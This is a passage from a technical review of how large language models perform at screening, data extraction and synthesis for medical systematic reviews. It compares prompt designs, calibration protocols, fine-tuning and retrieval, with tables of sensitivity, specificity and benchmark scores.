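The quotation comes first so that the model has the copied passage in its context when it writes the number. A program can also search the article for the quotation and reject the value if the quotation is missing. This catches invented quotations but not real ones about the wrong quantity. If the definition specifies deaths from any cause and the model copies a sentence about 400 deaths from heart disease, someone still has to notice the mismatch. The "not reported" option gives the model a correct answer when the article has no figure.

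### The same abstracts with different prompts

Cao and colleagues developed their screening prompt on 400 abstracts, half of them eligible, from a review of how many people had antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. They used the January 2024 version of GPT-4, which has since been replaced.

| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, decision only | 30% | 100% |
| Few-shot, ten examples, decision only | 56% | 100% |
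| Zero-shot with "think step by step" | 74.5% | 98% |
| Zero-shot, reasoning through each criterion | 86.5% | 96% |
| Abstract ScreenPrompt (adds objectives and advice about abstracts) | 94.5% | 94% |
| Abstract ScreenPrompt with ten worked examples | 98% | 73.5% |

In the first two rows, the prompt allowed the model to write only a code for its decision, so it had to decide at once. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes about the criteria first and predicts its decision partly from that text. The basic prompt also said to exclude any article that did not meet all the criteria, while the later ones said to include an article if uncertainty remained. In a separate test, more inclusive wording raised sensitivity by 6.5 percentage points, so reasoning probably accounts for most, but not all, of the rise from 30% to 74.5%.

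When the model reasoned freely, it sometimes skipped the exclusion criteria. Telling it to work through every criterion raised sensitivity by 12 points, and including the objectives and the advice about abstracts in the prompt added another 8.

Examples helped when the model gave only a decision, but were not worth the extra screening once it reasoned well. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 50 are eligible. At the rates in the table, adding ten worked examples to Abstract ScreenPrompt would keep about two more eligible studies and leave about 2,040 more ineligible ones for people to read. Cao and colleagues tried to restore specificity by making nine of every ten examples exclusions, but specificity fell further, to 69%. They suspect that the model confused the reasoning in the examples with facts about the abstract it was screening.

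They then applied Abstract ScreenPrompt to ten reviews, changing only the objectives and criteria. Sensitivity averaged 97.0%, compared with 53.4% for the basic prompt, and the lowest sensitivity in any review was 86.7%, compared with 16.7%. Overall accuracy did not reflect this difference. It was 88.4% for Abstract ScreenPrompt and 89.8% for the basic prompt, because most records in a search are ineligible and a model that rejects nearly everything is usually right.

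Full articles needed a different prompt layout. Specificity was 66.3% when the instructions came only after the article and 90.5% when they came only before it, but in the latter case the model sometimes gave a decision with no reasoning, possibly because the instruction to reason was thousands of words earlier. Putting the criteria and instructions both before and after the article raised specificity to 94.5%, with a sensitivity of 95%. A final version also numbered each criterion and averaged 97.5% sensitivity across the ten reviews.

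Four people with experience of systematic reviews screened five of the same reviews in the usual way, with two people judging each record. After full-text screening, they had kept an average of 75.1% of the studies that the original reviews included. The model's sensitivity was higher in all five reviews, and significantly so in four. Sensitivity here measures agreement with the original inclusion decisions, so some of the studies "missed" by the people or the model may reflect reasonable disagreements about vague criteria.

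The University of Toronto (2025) announced that the prompts had been published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* as templates for reviewers in any field. For the published version, *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) cites an average sensitivity of 97.7% and specificity of 85.2% on abstracts.

### From a development set to real search results

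A set in which half the records are eligible is convenient for comparing prompts but does not resemble the results of a real search. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, measured the difference. They repeated the searches from all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of Cochrane's database and obtained 119,695 records with abstracts. They used only zero-shot prompts and limited answers to five tokens, so the models could not write out any reasoning. The prompts ranged from neutral wording to an "extreme" bias towards inclusion.

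The researchers chose a prompt for each model using a development set of 800 records. This set contained all 271 eligible records, plus 23 ineligible ones from each review. They then ran the chosen prompts on the full set of records.

| Model and bias towards inclusion | Sensitivity, 800 → all | Specificity, 800 → all | Precision, 800 → all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, heavy | 100% → 100% | 39.3% → 41.9% | 45.8% → 0.4% |
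| GPT-4o, extreme | 91.1% → 90.4% | 89.6% → 94.9% | 81.8% → 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, heavy | 76.0% → 75.6% | 94.3% → 97.6% | 87.3% → 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, none | 87.1% → 84.1% | 67.5% → 77.6% | 57.8% → 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none | 81.9% → 82.3% | 96.6% → 98.2% | 92.5% → 9.6% |

Precision collapsed even though specificity rose. If π is the share of records that are eligible,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

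π was 34% in the development set and 0.23% in the full search results. The models wrongly kept ineligible records less often in the full search results, but there were over 200 times as many of them. GPT-4o kept about 6,300 records, of which 245 were eligible. This would reduce the reviewers' reading by about 95%, but they would miss 26 eligible records.

The steady sensitivity is weaker evidence than it appears because both sets contained the same 271 eligible records. The researchers had already used these records to choose the prompt, so the second figure comes from a repeat run and does not show how the prompts would perform on new reviews.

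Low precision after abstract screening is also normal to some extent. The original Cochrane reviewers had a precision of 23.5%, because many abstracts look eligible until someone reads the full article. Three people who screened the development set had sensitivities between 72.0% and 77.5%, lower than those of most models. The models did worse than the Cochrane reviewers mainly by passing on more unnecessary articles.

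Sanghera and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Cao and colleagues. When prompted with the extreme bias towards inclusion but no written reasoning, the model reached a sensitivity of only 60.5% on the development set. It averaged 97.0% with Abstract ScreenPrompt, though on other reviews. This suggests that, for this model, an instruction to include more could not replace written reasoning. However, GPT-4o reached about 91% without written reasoning in the Cochrane test, and only 79.5% with Abstract ScreenPrompt on the COVID-19 abstracts. The label "zero-shot" is therefore not enough to predict how well a prompt will screen.

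### Asking for data in smaller groups

Kataoka and colleagues improved GPT-4o's data extraction from ten trials of psoriasis drugs by requesting fewer items at once. When the model extracted everything in a single request, its average accuracy was 84.4%. Accuracy rose to 96.3% when they requested the items four at a time and asked again about each item for which the model had found no data. The item definitions and prompt style stayed the same. An earlier study had reached the same accuracy on these trials with Claude 2, an older model, but with people entering the requests by hand.

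The gain did not carry over to a larger set of articles on trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, many of which lacked some of the items. There, the method that had reached 96.3% lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%. It found almost the same share of the required values (72.8% instead of 73.5%), but specificity, here the share of items without data that the model left empty, fell from 70.4% to 2.8%. The repeated questions led the model to fill in nearly all of these items.

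A second question may hint that an answer exists, which would explain this result. The psoriasis trials had few missing items, so such a hint was usually right. Kataoka and colleagues also tried asking again only about items for which the model had found data. This raised specificity to 76.1%, with an overall accuracy of 71.9%. A review team could choose between the two versions according to how often the included articles omit the data, but would need to check a sample first. The ten psoriasis trials are a small test, and a somewhat favourable one because the researchers used the grouped requests to fix omissions they had seen in the results of the single request.

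Worked examples made less difference. The researchers gave GPT-4o up to five insomnia trials with the correct answers and had it use them to improve the item definitions. They tried three ways of presenting the trials, and accuracy on numerical items stayed between 66.3% and 73.4%.

### Models already trained to reason

The screening experiments above used models from 2023 and 2024 that answered directly unless prompted to reason. Developers have trained many newer models to write long intermediate reasoning even without an instruction to think step by step.

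Kataoka and colleagues ran o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, with the prompts they had developed for GPT-4o. On five newly published insomnia trials, accuracy was 75.3% for o3 and 61.6% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the test does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner experiment would give one reasoning model the same records with and without a chain-of-thought instruction.

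Until someone runs that experiment, the steps of the ScreenPrompt study offer some guidance. Part of the improvement came from having the model reason at all, which a reasoning model should do without being told. The rest came from information about the task: which criteria to check, what the review is for, and what to do when an abstract lacks the relevant information. A model can't work out by reasoning alone that a particular team wants to keep doubtful records. The general instruction to reason is therefore probably redundant for current models, but the list of criteria and the rule for missing information remain useful.

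A written judgement on each criterion also lets a reviewer compare it with the abstract and find the error behind a wrong decision. However, reasoning cannot supply facts that the model lacks. In the GhostCite test described earlier, switching on both reasoning and online search did not lower the average rate of invalid references.

### Asking for accuracy and for citations

Telling a model to be accurate can have the opposite effect. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two other prompts, one telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step and the other telling it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the models, the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference, but the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

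The table shows how many more summaries than original abstracts contained a broad conclusion, out of 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its lowest figure under the accuracy prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but have not tested, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction doesn't define inaccuracy. A model may treat "drug X reduces deaths" as an accurate summary of a trial in which drug X reduced deaths among men over 65. A more specific instruction would be to report results in the past tense, with the patients, dose and length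 of follow-up. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers enforce the past tense, but they did not measure whether that works.

Strict demands for references have a similar drawback when the model has no documents to cite. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents under different citation rules, then checked the references automatically against bibliographic databases. Stricter rules were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such rules, unsupported claims about concepts were the more frequent problem.

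With only 36 documents for four systems and several kinds of prompt, the direction of the result is more reliable than a rate for any single system would be. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models with five sets of instructions. They could verify fewer references when the instructions placed more constraints on them. The result also agrees with Naboulsi's finding that asking for citations increased fabrication most in post-trained models.

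Dropping the requirement to cite sources does not solve the problem for a reviewer, because it replaces false references, which a database search can expose, with claims that have no reference to check. Requiring citations makes more sense when the prompt contains retrieved passages that the model can cite by number.

### Sensitivity to wording

Most studies develop one good prompt, so it is hard to tell why that prompt works. Adam and colleagues wrote 515 prompts that varied systematically in length, focus and how much detail they included about the review. They tested the prompts on two sizes of Llama 3 and on Mistral Large, all open models from 2024, using titles and abstracts from four medical reviews, for a total of 12,360 runs.

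Including the eligibility criteria in the prompt raised F1 by 8.1 percentage points but lowered sensitivity by 4.7. The prompt with the highest sensitivity, 98.8%, consisted of the sentence "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and instructions on the answer format. Its specificity was 8.7%, so it kept more than 90% of the ineligible records. The prompt with the highest F1 had a sensitivity of 72.2% and a specificity of 66.1%.

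These figures make it hard to accept Adam and colleagues' conclusion that shorter, more general prompts may suit early screening. A program that kept 91% of records at random would be nearly as sensitive and would save as much work. By their own estimate, their most sensitive prompts would save only a little over a week on a 67-week review. The results do show that criteria can lead a model to reject eligible studies as well as ineligible ones. ScreenPrompt also contained detailed criteria, but it combined them with reasoning and a rule to include doubtful records, and its sensitivity stayed high.

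Wording that suits one model can fail with another. In the Cochrane test, GPT-4o did best when the prompt was most strongly biased towards inclusion, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with no such bias. Cao and colleagues wrote Abstract ScreenPrompt for the January 2024 version of GPT-4. On the same abstracts, the prompt's sensitivity fell from 94.5% to 83.5% with the April version and to 79.5% with GPT-4o in May. A team that switches to a newer model during a review therefore needs to test its prompt again, even if the new model is generally better.

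### Repeated runs

The same prompt can also give different answers on different days. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the program always picks the most probable token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Chat websites usually do not let users change the temperature, so a team may have to use the developer's programming interface.

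In screening, results varied little between runs at a low temperature. Sanghera and colleagues ran each prompt three times and measured agreement with kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. The median kappa across reviews was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.83 among the three human screeners. GPT-3.5 had a median of 0.87, but its kappa fell to 0.49 in one review.

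Consistency is useful for an audit, but it limits the errors that repeated runs can correct. If a model kept each eligible record with a probability of 80%, independently in every run, a majority vote over 11 runs would keep about 99% of them. When Cao and colleagues held such a vote with Abstract ScreenPrompt, sensitivity rose by only about 2 points in each of two reviews. Sensitivity was already high, which left limited room for improvement, but many of the remaining errors must have recurred from run to run. Reviewers can still use voting to miss fewer studies by keeping a record if, say, three of the 11 runs favour it, though they would then have more to read.

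### Calibrating a prompt on labelled records

Teams usually improve a prompt by trying it on records they have already screened and rewording it after each mistake. If they then report its score on those same records, they may overstate how well it works. Suppose 50 prompts each have a true sensitivity of 90%. The chance that a given prompt finds all 20 eligible records in a sample is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.88⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The team would choose that prompt and report a sensitivity of 100%. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. It also affects the scores of the best prompts in the test by Adam and colleagues, because those scores come from the records used to select the prompts.

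Susnjak (2026), in *A reproducible optimisation protocol for calibrating prompt-based large language model workflows*, sets out a way to avoid this:

1. The team fixes the eligibility criteria and the form of the answer. Nothing may change them during calibration.
2. It divides the labelled records into training, validation and test sets.
3. It defines a score. In Susnjak's example, a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong inclusion 0.4 and a wrong exclusion 0.
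4. A small model screens the training records. A stronger model examines its mistakes and rewrites the instructions around the criteria.
5. The program keeps the version that scores best on the validation set.
6. The team runs that version on the test set and saves the prompt, the data splits, the settings and the predictions.

Susnjak tried the protocol with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 1,194 records from a review of software defects, using five random splits. Before calibration, sensitivity was 89.6% and F1 was 0.840. A small search budget raised sensitivity to 93.8% but made the model include more records overall. A medium budget gave the best F1, 0.848, an improvement no larger than its variation between splits. The largest budget did worse than the medium one, probably because the instructions had begun to overfit the validation set. A team that looked only at its validation score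 could have missed the drop.

In an ordinary review, where few records are eligible, the scoring rule can favour a prompt that misses many of them. Susnjak's baseline figures imply that about 62% of the test records were eligible. Suppose instead that only 10 records in 100 are. A prompt that keeps all 10 and wrongly keeps 30 others gets 70 decisions right and scores 70 + 30 × 0.4 = 82 points. A prompt that misses 4 of the 10 and wrongly keeps 5 others gets 91 decisions right and scores higher, with 91 + 5 × 0.4 = 93 points. Susnjak advises teams to set the value of a wrong inclusion for their own review and to test alternatives. With so few eligible records, they would also need to penalise a wrong exclusion much more heavily than a wrong inclusion, or set a minimum sensitivity.

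Small reviews do not contain enough eligible studies to test a prompt. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 95%, a prompt has to find all of about 60 eligible records that were not used to develop it. Half of the 23 Cochrane reviews had nine or fewer eligible records. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* used five studies per review to refine its prompts, too few to reveal how much the sensitivity of its models would differ. In the subsequent abstract screening, Llama 3.1 had a sensitivity of at least 90% in all five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 ranged from 77% to 89%.

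A team with a small review can start from a prompt template that others have tested on many reviews, and have people check a sample of the records the model rejects. Living reviews, which researchers update as new studies appear, offer a better test of prompts. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* split the original search of a living review on loss of pleasure into development and test sets, then validated its prompts on records from two later updates, which resemble the records the model would have to screen next.

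## Fine-tuning and how it compares with retrieval

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike retrieval and prompt design, so the model keeps what it has learned from one request to the next. A review team could use fine-tuning to teach a model a task, such as filling in an extraction table, or the contents of the included papers. Fine-tuning has worked better for teaching tasks than for teaching facts.

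### Kinds of further training

Continued pre-training further trains a model to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but on text from one field. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of medical articles so that it learns the vocabulary and some of the facts.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses a developer wants. For screening, each prompt would contain the eligibility criteria and an abstract, and the response would be "include" or "exclude". Training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable.

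Developers can also train a model on judgements of responses. In preference training, someone marks which of two responses to a prompt is better, and the model learns to favour responses like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score could reward correct facts or well-supported citations. The model learns whatever the score rewards, so a score that only marks answers right or wrong can teach it to guess, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

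### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is again 4,096 by 4,096, so it can change every entry of W. But training has to find only

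4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

numbers, which is 0.78% of the original matrix. The price is that BA cannot be just any matrix, because each of its rows is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. This is often enough to teach a format or a narrow task.

B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Many programs multiply BA by a constant that sets the strength of the correction. A team can store B and A in a small file for each task and use all the files with the same model.

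LoRA makes fine-tuning practical on modest hardware, but the result still depends on the training data. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned with LoRA on synthetic text that nobody had fact-checked. On 50 test prompts, a model judge gave the original and fine-tuned models different accuracy scores 18 times, and the original scored higher in 16 of those. Both models answered nearly every prompt, so refusals do not explain the original's higher scores.

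### A model fine-tuned on one review's papers

Susnjak (2023), in *PRISMA-DFLLM*, proposed conducting systematic reviews with models fine-tuned for the field in question. Susnjak, Hwang and colleagues tried this in *Automating Research Synthesis with Domain-Specific Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), using open models and the 17 papers of a published review:

1. They extracted information from the papers and had GPT-4 turn it into questions and answers.
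2. They added tokens to the training data that identified the source paper, so that the model would learn to name the source along with the answer.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and asked it test questions.
4. They labelled the answers with categories from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The evidence may support a statement, refute it or be insufficient to decide. A second score graded how consistent each answer was with the expected one.

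The evidence supported 87.7% to 89.2% of the fine-tuned models' answers. It supported 84.7% of the answers produced with retrieval from the extracted data, but only 18.3% of those produced with retrieval from the raw papers. Retrieval did almost as well as fine-tuning once it could search the same material, so most of the success seems to come from preparing the data carefully.

The test also favoured fine-tuning, because the test questions were reworded training questions. A high score shows that the model retained the answers it had seen, but a reviewer needs more than that. The evidence refuted 42.7% of the answers to questions that required information from several studies. This result is more important, because the purpose of a review is to combine studies.

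The source tokens are less reliable as citations than the passage numbers in a RAG system, which a program can look up. A fine-tuned model generates the source token from its weights, like the rest of the answer, so it can attach the wrong paper to a correct statement or the right paper to a false one.

Susnjak also co-wrote a review of retrieval, *Automating Systematic Literature Reviews with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Han, Susnjak and Mathrani, October 2024). It proposes using retrieval for searching, screening, extraction and synthesis, and lists adding domain-specific models as a topic for future research.

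Other studies of fine-tuning on research literature report improvements, but on measures that are weak evidence of accuracy. *Empowering Meta-Analysis* (Ahad, Sultan and colleagues, 2024) found that 87.6% of the meta-analysis abstracts from its fine-tuned models were relevant, though a relevant abstract can still give the wrong effect. *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) found that fine-tuned models' answers to 100 test questions were closer to the reference answers in wording and meaning.

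### What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects what it already knows. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model since replaced, and simple questions such as where a person or place is located. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples to find out which facts it knew. They classed a fact as highly known if the model's most probable answer was always right, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even with random sampling. Two categories in between covered facts it sometimes got right.

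They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions without giving it any documents. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown facts had barely reduced its accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the training examples, and its accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen.

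A linear equation described the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Suppose half the training examples are known and half unknown. If the model learns all the known ones and none of the unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%. The drop was much larger when the training set contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on test questions that the original model had known very well was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes.

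Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing the unknown examples limited the damage. Both are awkward for a team that wants the model to learn recent trial results, because those results are the unknown examples.

Later studies confirm the effect and show more precisely when it occurs. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The smallest model's accuracy on facts it knew before fine-tuning, and that were not in the training set, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

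To reduce the loss, they added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

The distillation loss measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, which the researchers saved after one pass through the known facts. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. With the penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts as without it, and accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points, to 91%. With LoRA, accuracy on old facts was between 78% and 84% at every rank the researchers tried, close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning.

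The forgetting seems to be caused by interference between similar names. When Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about made-up places with realistic names, it forgot facts about real places. When the places had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. Drug and trial names often resemble one another, so teaching a model the results of many new trials could cause the same interference, although the researchers did not test medical names.

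Fine-tuning on even a small amount of new information can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and controlled which of these facts a small Qwen model had already learned. When every training example of one type, such as field of study, was new, accuracy on known facts of the same type fell by more than half. A small set of entirely new examples did more harm than a set that mixed them with known ones. Adding some known facts late in training restored much of the lost accuracy. A review of a new class of drugs could easily produce training data in which every effect estimate is new to the model.

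All these experiments measured answers from memory. They do not show that a fine-tuned model would misread an abstract in its prompt.

### Training a model to stay within what it knows

If new facts cause the damage, developers can leave them out and use fine-tuning only to teach behaviour. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this with 3,468 ordinary training conversations. They split each response into claims and had a second model write five questions about each factual claim. The model they planned to train, Qwen 3 4B, then answered each question twice. They removed any claim it could not recall consistently, and replaced the whole response with a refusal if too little remained.

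They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The evidence supported 36.0% of the model's claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2% after training on the filtered responses. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. One of the study's measures, which counts a refusal as fully supported, rose from 34.1 to 76.4. The more cautious model may suit a reviewer who would otherwise have to check every claim, but it does not help anyone who needs the missing facts.

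### Models fine-tuned on scientific papers

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared seven existing models fine-tuned for science with the general models they came from. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph from memory on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, then gave references for it.

To score the references, the researchers combined the share that existed with a form of recall that expected five real references per answer. For example, if a model gives four references and two exist, its precision is 2/4 and its recall 2/5, for a score of 0.44. All seven fine-tuned models scored lower than their originals:

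| Original model | Fine-tuned for science | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenScholar-8B | 0.400 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.323 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B | S1-Base 8B | 0.274 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B | S1-Base 32B | 0.373 | 0.231 |
| Tulu 2 7B | SciTulu 7B | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B | SciTulu 70B | 0.300 | 0.177 |

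Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave the models no documents in the prompt, so OpenScholar-8B's score probably reflects the fine-tuned model without the search pipeline that normally supplies its references. The score is therefore consistent with the earlier test, in which OpenScholar-8B fabricated no citations.

The fine-tuned models also used slightly more assertive language, although they gave their own words lower probabilities on average. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. However, the difference in assertiveness was tiny, with medians of 4.87 and 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 6.

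The results for factual claims were less consistent, with OpenScholar-8B doing better than Llama on one of the two automatic measures and worse on the other. Both measures are rough, and even the better one agreed only modestly with human judgements (a kappa of 0.27). The result for references is more reliable because software can check whether a title exists, and a manual check of 115 references found the software right 90% of the time.

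### Meta-analyses with and without the abstracts

*MedMeta*, which Ha, Favre and Portet published in May 2026, allows a direct comparison between medical fine-tuning and retrieval. The task is to write the conclusion of a published meta-analysis. The researchers chose 81 meta-analyses from 2018 to 2025, with 2,250 primary studies in 24 medical specialties, and tested seven model versions under six conditions:

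- **Title only:** The model writes a conclusion from the meta-analysis's title.
- **Reasoning from memory:** It breaks the title into questions, answers them and drafts a conclusion. If a model evaluator finds the draft inadequate, it writes new questions and revises.
- **Search, 5 or 10 results:** The program retrieves 5 or 10 abstracts for each question from a collection of 25,000. These are two separate conditions.
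- **Oracle retrieval:** The model receives the abstracts of exactly the studies in the meta-analysis, with a median of 11.
- **Negated abstracts:** It receives the same abstracts after another model has reversed their findings.

Three model judges compared each conclusion with the published one. A score of 5 means the two are equivalent, 3 means the main findings match but details are missing, and 0 means the conclusions contradict each other.

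| Model | Title only | Reasoning from memory | Search, 5 | Search, 10 | Oracle | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.68 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.27 | 2.53 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
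| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.30 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma, Google's open model, so comparing them shows the effect of specialisation on the same architecture. Given only the title, MedGemma scored 0.20 points higher than Gemma. Giving Gemma the right abstracts raised its score by 0.98 points, almost five times as much. When both models had the abstracts, MedGemma led by only 0.14 points. Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of the size, scored the same as MedGemma with the right abstracts.

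The size of retrieval's advantage over fine-tuning depends on the baseline. When the models reasoned from memory, MedGemma scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma. Giving Gemma the right abstracts raised its score by 0.81 over the same baseline, so retrieval still had about twice the effect of medical training. The strongest models gained much less from oracle retrieval. Gemini's score rose by 0.26 over reasoning from memory, and o4-mini's gain of 0.09 was well within the margin of error. These two models may have already known more of the literature, and some of the published conclusions may have been in their training data.

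Reasoning from memory raised every model's score over the title-only condition. *MedMeta* reports a gain of about 30% to 33%, but its scores show gains from 11% for Gemma to 49% for the DeepSeek version of Qwen3. The reasoning condition also includes a round of feedback and revision, so the gain does not come from chain-of-thought prompting alone. Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, however, lowered its score in every condition that supplied correct abstracts or no abstracts.

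The best score, 3.17, came from Gemini with ten search results per question, although the paper's abstract attributes it to oracle retrieval. The two conditions differ by only 0.01, which suggests that irrelevant abstracts had little effect on Gemini's score. But the search was fairly easy, because the other 22,750 abstracts in the collection were a random selection from PubMed, and a study of eye surgery is simple to tell apart from a trial of a heart drug. In a real search, most of the wrong results closely resemble the relevant ones, such as trials of the right drug in the wrong patients.

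The best score is only slightly above the level for a conclusion that gets the main finding right but leaves out details. These could be the size of the effect or the certainty of the evidence, which readers of a meta-analysis need. The seven model versions date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

### The negated abstracts

When given negated abstracts, every model scored about 1, lower than when given the title alone. The researchers call this a universal failure to recognise false evidence. The prompt explains much of it. It told the models to rely strictly on the supplied context, add no external knowledge and not comment on its completeness. A model that objected to the abstracts would have broken these rules.

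The rewritten findings also had to be medically plausible, and they all pointed the same way. A human reviewer who was given 11 abstracts that agreed, and told to use nothing else, would probably have drawn the same false conclusion. The scores show that the models follow the documents they receive even when they may have learned otherwise in training. Testing whether they can recognise false evidence would require running the test again with a prompt that asks them to flag suspicious findings.

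### The judges and the annotators

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B. o4-mini therefore judged its own conclusions, and the other two judged conclusions by smaller models from their own families. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a further advantage. Before the test, the researchers asked it whether each published conclusion could follow from the abstracts, and they drew the final 81 papers from the 187 of 1,463 that it rated highly. The benchmark therefore contains only cases that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came first, had already found feasible. The comparison between Gemma and MedGemma is more reliable, because neither model was used to choose the papers or score the results.

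To check the judges, nine people scored conclusions by Gemma and MedGemma for 20 of the meta-analyses. *MedMeta* calls them medical experts, but they were three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth, with about two years of experience or less. They could probably compare two conclusions, but they were less qualified to notice when a published conclusion was itself doubtful, which neither they nor the judges were asked to do.

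Scores from human and model judges had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the model and condition, but could still differ a lot for single conclusions. For MedGemma with oracle retrieval, 95% of the differences should lie between −1.18 and +1.46 points. This range implies a standard deviation of about 0.67, and averaging over 81 conclusions reduces the random error to about 0.07. Random disagreement therefore cannot explain Gemma's gain of nearly a point from the abstracts.

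With oracle retrieval, people scored Gemma's conclusions 0.31 points higher than the judges did, and MedGemma's 0.14 points higher. These figures differ by 0.17, which is more than the gap of 0.14 between the two models, so who does the scoring could matter for that gap. The difference between the models with oracle retrieval was not significant in either the judges' scores (p = 0.054) or the human scores (p = 0.29). With 20 human-scored cases per condition, a small benefit from medical training can't be ruled out.

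The model judges were at least better than BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Gemini's BERTScore was 0.855 with the correct abstracts and 0.845 with the negated ones, so the measure barely distinguished a true conclusion from its opposite.

### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

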